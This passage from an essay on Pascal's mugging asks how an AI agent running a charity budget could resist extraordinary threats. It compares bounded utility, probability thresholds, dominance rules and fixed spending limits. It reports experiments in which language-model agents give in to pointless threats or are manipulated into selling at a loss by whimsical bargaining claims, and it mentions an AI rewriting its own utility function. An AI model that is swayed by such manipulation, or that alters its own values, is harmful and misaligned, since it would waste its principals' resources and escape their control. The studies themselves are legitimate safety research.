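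Expert opinion might help to choose between the classes. A commenter under *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* cites a survey of machine learning researchers published around the same time as the 2022 essay. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad long-run effect, such as extinction, though a quarter put the chance at zero. People who predict the end of the world don't usually have that much support from specialists in the relevant subject. But only 17 percent of the researchers contacted replied, and another commenter worried that the organization behind the survey had links to people who already wanted to warn the public.

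Predictions that can be tested before the catastrophe would provide better evidence. If AI belongs with dangerous technologies, we should expect smaller accidents of the kind the warnings describe, and the people giving the warnings should be able to describe those accidents in advance. If it belongs with failed prophecies, we should expect the predicted dates to keep moving and the specific predictions to turn out wrong. A donor can check this without understanding all the mathematics, but only if someone has written the predictions down beforehand.

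Such evidence mainly bears on the size of the risk. In Thornley's terms, it can raise the ceiling on what a gift could achieve, but the donor also needs a record of how often similar work has made a technology safer. One commenter imagines a woman, Cassie, who makes a hundred specific predictions, all correct, and then predicts that her country will explode. It can be saved only if every adult stamps the same foot, but stamping the wrong one will destroy it at once. A politician starts a movement for the left foot. Cassie's record is an excellent reason to believe her about the explosion, but not to prefer the left foot to the right. The commenter would ignore the politician, and suggests asking Cassie what would happen if everyone stamped their right foot.

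## An AI agent that receives an extraordinary claim

A donor can spend months checking a forecaster's record before giving money. Suppose instead that a charity has put an AI agent in charge of its budget. The agent reads messages and makes payments by itself, and it receives a claim it cannot check.

The charity buys bed nets and saves one life, on average, for every $4,000. A stranger called Percy writes to the agent that 10³⁰ people will die unless it sends him $4,000. The agent gives his claim a probability of 10⁻²⁰. Then another stranger, Nora, writes that 10⁴⁰ people will die if it does pay Percy. She offers even less evidence than he did, and the agent gives her claim a probability of 10⁻²².

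An agent that maximizes expected utility, and counts every death equally no matter how many there are, would pay Percy if it had heard only from him. Refusing him leads to 10⁻²⁰ × 10³⁰ = 10¹⁰ expected deaths, and paying him leads to one. Nora's message raises the expected deaths from paying to 10⁻²² × 10⁴⁰ = 10¹⁸, so the agent now refuses. Percy can get the agent to pay after all by writing again with a larger number, unless the agent's probabilities fall as fast as the numbers grow.

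Percy and Nora could also stop naming numbers and each threaten ten times as many people as anybody else does. No two positive finite numbers are each ten times the other, so the agent couldn't begin the calculation.

If the agent's probabilities do fall in proportion to the numbers, it no longer matters who names the larger number, and the agent has to decide who has better evidence. It also has to decide whether to count people who haven't written. Somebody might be planning to punish the agent for paying without announcing it, and Hiller and Hasan's many-muggers reply works only if the possibilities on each side balance. The agent can't judge that balance well from its inbox, which contains claims only from people who wanted it to do something.

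### A limit on how bad things can get

Bounded utility, one of de Blanc's suggestions for keeping expected utilities finite, puts a limit on how good or bad any outcome can be. One simple version counts *N* deaths as

*L* × *N* / (*L* + *N*),

where *L* is the limit. If *L* is large, a single death counts almost in full, but no number of deaths counts for more than *L*. The table applies this to the two messages. The costs are in expected lives and leave out the one life that the $4,000 could save.

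| Limit (*L*) | Cost of refusing, from Percy's claim | Cost of paying, from Nora's claim | Choice after Percy's message | Choice after both messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁸ | Pay | Refuse |
| 10³⁵ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹³ | Pay | Refuse |
| 10²⁵ | 10⁵ | 10³ | Pay | Pay |
| 10¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹² | Refuse | Refuse |

With a limit of 10¹⁰, roughly the number of people alive, neither message matters compared with one life. With a limit of 10²⁵, Percy's and Nora's threats count as practically the same harm, so the agent obeys Percy because he is more credible. With a limit of 10³⁵, it obeys Nora because her number is larger. A limit stops people from gaining influence by naming ever larger numbers, but whoever sets it also decides what the agent does in this case. Choosing 10¹⁰ because it gives the right answer would be as ad hoc as the formulas Pascal tried on the mugger.

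Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, are especially skeptical that harm has a limit, since an extra year of a bad life doesn't seem less bad because many others came before it. A designer might still impose a limit as a safety device, but the agent would then behave strangely near it. Suppose the limit is 10¹⁰ and the agent has to choose between a 10.1 percent risk of a trillion deaths and a 10 percent risk of ten trillion. It counts a trillion deaths as 99 percent of the limit and ten trillion as 99.9 percent, so it accepts the risk of ten trillion deaths to make a disaster a tenth of a percentage point less likely.

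A limit can also make the agent's choices depend on things it can't affect. Beckstead and Thomas point out that if value has a ceiling and enough wonderful things happened in remote galaxies long ago, greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people today might have only trivial value. The designer can avoid this by applying the limit separately to what is at stake in each decision, but then it matters what counts as one decision. With a limit of 10¹⁰, a thousand decisions that each put ten billion lives at risk count about 500 times as much as one decision that puts the same ten trillion lives at risk.

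### Ignoring what is too improbable

The philosopher Bradley Monton thinks the agent should treat small enough probabilities as zero. He calls this Nicolausian discounting, after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in a 1714 letter. *Bounding the Long Tail* (2026) proposes a threshold of this kind for AI agents, adjusted to the context, to stop people from exploiting them with offers like the mugger's. It also recommends bounded utility and well-calibrated priors.

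With a threshold of 10⁻¹², the agent would ignore both Percy and Nora and buy bed nets, however large the claimed payoffs. But the threshold applies to outcomes, so somebody has to decide what counts as a single outcome.

Hiller and Hasan's mugger raises this problem when he points out that he might be about to knock Pascal out. Suppose the chance that he does so during a particular second is 10 percent. If Pascal divides that second into a quadrillion instants, the chance of a blow at any one of them is 10⁻¹⁶. Each chance is below the threshold, so Pascal ignores them all and stands still. If he treats the same danger as one outcome, its probability is far above the threshold and he steps back. Hiller and Hasan's Pascal avoids the problem because he has no threshold.

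The agent could overlook any ordinary risk this way, such as the failure of the charity's bank. Percy can also exploit the division by being vague. A warning that something terrible will happen to a great many people is more probable than any specific story about who will die and how, because it covers all those stories. If the agent gives the vague warning a probability of one in a billion, the warning passes the threshold, though none of the stories would pass by itself.

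Beckstead and Thomas add that ordinary discounting fails when outcomes form a continuous range. If you will receive a random length of happy life between zero and one year, each exact length has probability zero, and you can't ignore all of them.

They describe a repair called tail discounting. The agent orders the possible outcomes from worst to best and sets aside a small share of the probability at each end, say 10⁻¹². It chooses by the average of the rest and uses the two ends only to break ties. The agent no longer ignores the mugger's blow, because a blow is about equally bad at every instant, so all the instants are grouped together in the ordering, with a combined probability of 10 percent. Percy's 10³⁰ deaths are in the part set aside, so the agent still refuses him.

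The repair makes the agent very sensitive to small differences in probability near the threshold. If it gives a threat to 10³⁰ people a probability of 0.9 × 10⁻¹², it ignores the threat. At 1.1 × 10⁻¹², the excess of 10⁻¹³ counts in full, giving about 10¹⁷ expected lives. Someone who knows the threshold only has to make his threat believable enough to slightly exceed it. As with the million small gifts to AI safety, the result also depends on whether the agent judges each payment separately or many together.

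### Better at every level

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2019) tries to base a rule on stochastic dominance, without a limit or a threshold. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. There seems to be no reason to choose a dominated option.

By itself, the rule is too permissive. Refusing Percy gives the agent a better chance of saving one more life, while paying him reduces the chance of the worst outcome. Neither option dominates, so the agent may do either. For the same reason, the agent may also skip a sensible precaution, such as giving up one life to remove an even chance of losing 1,000.

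Tarsney's solution includes the agent's uncertainty about the rest of the world. An agent that cares about the total amount of value that exists doesn't know how large that total is apart from the effects of its own choice. Adding this background uncertainty to both options can make one dominate the other.

Suppose the agent can give up one life to remove a risk *p* of losing *N* lives. Measure the background in lives, and let *F*(*t*) be the probability that it is no higher than *t*. Paying dominates if, for every *t*,

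*F*(*t* + 1) − *F*(*t*) ≤ *p* × [*F*(*t* + *N*) − *F*(*t*)].

The left side is the chance that the background lies in a range one life wide, and the bracket is the chance that it lies in a range *N* lives wide. For the sensible precaution, *p* is one half and *N* is 1,000. If the agent's uncertainty extends fairly evenly over many thousands of lives, the wide range is about 1,000 times as probable as the narrow one, so the condition is easy to meet. (The distribution must also thin out slowly enough at the extremes.)

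For Percy, *p* is 10⁻²⁰ and the bracket is at most 1, so the condition fails if any range one life wide has a probability above 10⁻²⁰. An agent whose uncertainty extends over only a few billion lives may refuse him. This agrees with Tarsney's general result that background uncertainty is less likely to make a gamble compulsory when the case for it rests on a tiny probability of an extreme payoff.

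The remaining choice is how much of the world to include in the background. Tarsney cites Bostrom's estimate that a future civilization could support the equivalent of 10⁵² human lives. If the agent's uncertainty extends fairly evenly over that many lives, a range one life wide has a probability of about 10⁻⁵², and paying Percy can become compulsory again. With a narrower background, the agent is permitted either to pay or to refuse, and hearing from Nora doesn't change that. The agent still has to do one or the other, so its designers need another rule for choosing between permitted options.

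### Reckless, timid or non-transitive

Beckstead and Thomas argue that no rule can avoid every unwelcome result. In their story, you are dying and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 0.999. You accept, and he offers 100 years with probability 0.999². Each trade multiplies the payoff by ten and makes it only 0.1 percent less likely. After 50,000 trades, your ticket offers 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working, and you die that night.

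Each trade looks like an improvement, but the last ticket looks much worse than the first. A theory has to accept at least one of these results:

- It can be reckless, and recommend giving up any sure good for a tiny enough chance of something vast. Expected utility without a limit does this.
- It can be timid, and at some point permit you to turn down a payoff of any size to avoid a slight loss of probability. Bounded utility and tail discounting do this.
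- It can be non-transitive, and hold that one ticket is better than a second, and the second better than a third, but that the first isn't better than the third. An agent with such preferences might trade in a circle and pay a small fee each time round.

Beckstead and Thomas have a strong argument against timidity, though timidity sounds like the natural choice for an agent with somebody else's money. A machine has a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives. A timid theory might imply that this is no worse than a 9.9 percent chance of saving any number of lives, however large. A second machine is equally likely to work. It saves 10,000 lives in 99 percent of those cases, but malfunctions in the other 1 percent and saves only 999. This is clearly better. The next machine usually saves 100,000, or 998 if it malfunctions. After a thousand improvements, the machine has a 9.9 percent chance of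 saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives, and a malfunction saves nobody. The timid theory implies that this is no better than the original machine. Anyone who holds the theory must therefore either reject at least one improvement that multiplies the usual number saved by ten and at worst saves one fewer person, or give up transitivity.

Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, accepts the reckless result, which he calls fanaticism. In his example, someone with $2,000 can either buy bed nets and certainly save a life, or fund research into running minds on positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson admits his intuition favors the nets, but he doesn't trust intuitions about small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as willing to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a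 false match as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1 percent risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk.

Wilkinson argues that rejecting fanaticism has stranger results than accepting it. For example, if we reject it, the ranking of two options could depend on events in ancient Egypt that neither option can affect. He later defended this argument in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* against objections by Russell and the philosopher Zachary Goodsell.

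The studies of jurors and patients give us good reason to doubt our feelings about small risks, but also to doubt anyone who claims to know that Percy's probability is 10⁻²⁰ and not 10⁻⁴⁰. Even if fanaticism is true, it doesn't follow that the agent should pay him, because fanaticism doesn't determine what probability Percy deserves or whether Nora deserves a higher one. A fanatical agent could refuse Percy because of Nora or someone who never wrote.

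In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), Schwitzgebel responds to the trilemma by arguing that people can do without decision theory when it leads to bad results, and that the theory breaks down when values are huge. This seems right about people. But an agent that can only maximize expected utility has no other way to decide unless its designers supply one and specify how huge values must be for the agent to use it. The designers would then have a threshold for values instead of one for probabilities.

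### An agent with a reputation

So far the agent has treated Percy's message as a single event. But if it pays him, others may hear about it and send similar messages. Suppose ten people a year would write to an agent that never pays, and a million to one that does. If all the extra writers are swindlers, a message to the paying agent is 100,000 times less likely to be sincere. Messages like Percy's are a natural reference class for judging his, but the share of them that are sincere depends partly on the agent's own rule for when to pay.

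This alone doesn't defeat Percy, because he can make up for it by naming a number 100,000 times larger. It matters more whether he is making a threat or giving a warning. If he is warning the agent about an asteroid, the agent's reputation for refusing has no effect on the danger. If he would cause the deaths himself, he may not bother to threaten an agent that always refuses.

Suppose there is a 10⁻¹⁶ chance that someone with the power to kill 10³⁰ people will threaten to do so if an agent has a policy of paying, and a 10⁻²⁰ chance if it has a policy of refusing. An agent with a policy of paying can't always find the money, and fails to pay in one case in 1,000. The chance of the deaths is then 10⁻¹⁹ under a policy of paying and 10⁻²⁰ under a policy of refusing. Refusing is ten times safer, even for an agent that places no upper limit on the total value of the lives at stake. But if the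 agent failed to pay in only one case in 100,000, paying would be ten times safer. To choose between the policies, the agent would need to know how beings with extraordinary powers react to each, and it has no record of any such beings.

An agent might also change its own values. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. Someone claims to control the universe and threatens to destroy paperclips on a cosmic scale unless the AI hands over some resources. The AI might rewrite its utility function so that giving in to such threats no longer maximizes utility. This could deter people who learn of the change. But if the new values also make the AI ignore true warnings, it could lose a great many paperclips, a seriously bad outcome by its original values.

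*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) studies a way to make threats less harmful. Suppose a rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking a business unless its agent gives in. The owner can give the agent a surrogate goal, so that it cares as much about stopping the rival from burning $100 as about stopping the advertisements. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success, but the owner loses nothing if the agent refuses. This works only if the rival believes that the agent cares about burnt money. A surrogate goal helps with threats that people carry out, but it doesn't help if Percy is bluffing, because the agent is as likely to pay him as before.

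The charity could instead set fixed limits that no argument can override, such as forbidding the agent to send money to any account that staff haven't approved. Prohibitions like this work well when people make conflicting demands, because the agent can obey every prohibition at once by doing nothing, whereas it can't satisfy both Percy and Nora. A fixed limit also protects the agent from very persuasive messages, which skilled swindlers are likely to write.

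The drawback is that the agent will refuse even if Percy is telling the truth. The limit also has to cover the right cases. A rule against paying people who say that others will die would also block payment to a supplier who warns that children will go without nets unless the charity settles its bill. The rule about approved accounts avoids this problem because the agent doesn't have to decide what kind of claim it has received. The staff still have to decide which accounts to approve, and Percy can make the same claim to them.

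### Agents built on language models

The agent in this example has explicit probabilities and a utility function. Many of today's AI agents run on large language models, which are trained to continue text and then to follow instructions. Such an agent may write out an expected-utility calculation, but it doesn't choose its actions by maximizing a fixed utility function. The theorems about utility maximizers therefore don't predict what it would do with Percy's message, and experiments are a better guide.

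Oesterheld and colleagues built 101 threat scenarios. In early trials, some models seemed never to give in, but even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, in which the threatener would spend money on something harmless, at the same rate as real ones. The researchers suggest that this comes from the models' training text, because people seldom make pointless threats, and when someone makes an odd threat there is usually a reason to think it will work. If so, the models were judging pointless threats as part of the much larger class of threats that people make for a reason.

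The researchers had to add instructions against giving in to pointless threats before they could test surrogate goals. Some of their experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are several generations old, so newer models may behave differently.

In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Microsoft researchers Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how agents respond to implausible claims in a small market. One agent sold coffee beans to another. Each bean was worth $4 to the seller and $8 to the buyer, so both could gain from any price in between. When GPT-5 played both sides for 1,000 rounds without special instructions, neither side ever made a loss. The researchers then used 2,500 Wikipedia articles to generate about 30,000 strange bargaining strategies for the buyer, such as inventing a legal rule or a technical fault that kept the price low.

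| Model acting as seller | Share of negotiations in which it sold at a loss |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.2% |
| GPT-5 | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model | 17.1% |

The models handled familiar tactics well, including ordinary pressure and appeals to authority. Huang and colleagues think the odd strategies worked because safety training concentrates on tricks that fool people, and those strategies would fool hardly anybody. They say forthcoming work finds a similar pattern in newer models, including GPT-5.4.

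The 0.5 percent loss rate is an average over a large collection of strategies. A real attacker would try many of them, keep the ones that worked and use them again. His success rate could be much higher, though the results don't show by how much.

Neither experiment involved a tiny chance of an astronomical harm, and no published test of that kind has been found. The coffee sellers could lose at most $40 worth of beans, and the false claims were about ordinary things like prices and payments. If language models are best at resisting familiar tricks, Percy's message may be one of the easier ones to refuse, because people have been writing about Pascal's mugging since 2007. A test that used only the well-known version, with magic powers and a number too large to write out, could therefore make an agent look safer than it is. A better test would also include unfamiliar claims of the same kind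 and pairs of messages with opposite demands.
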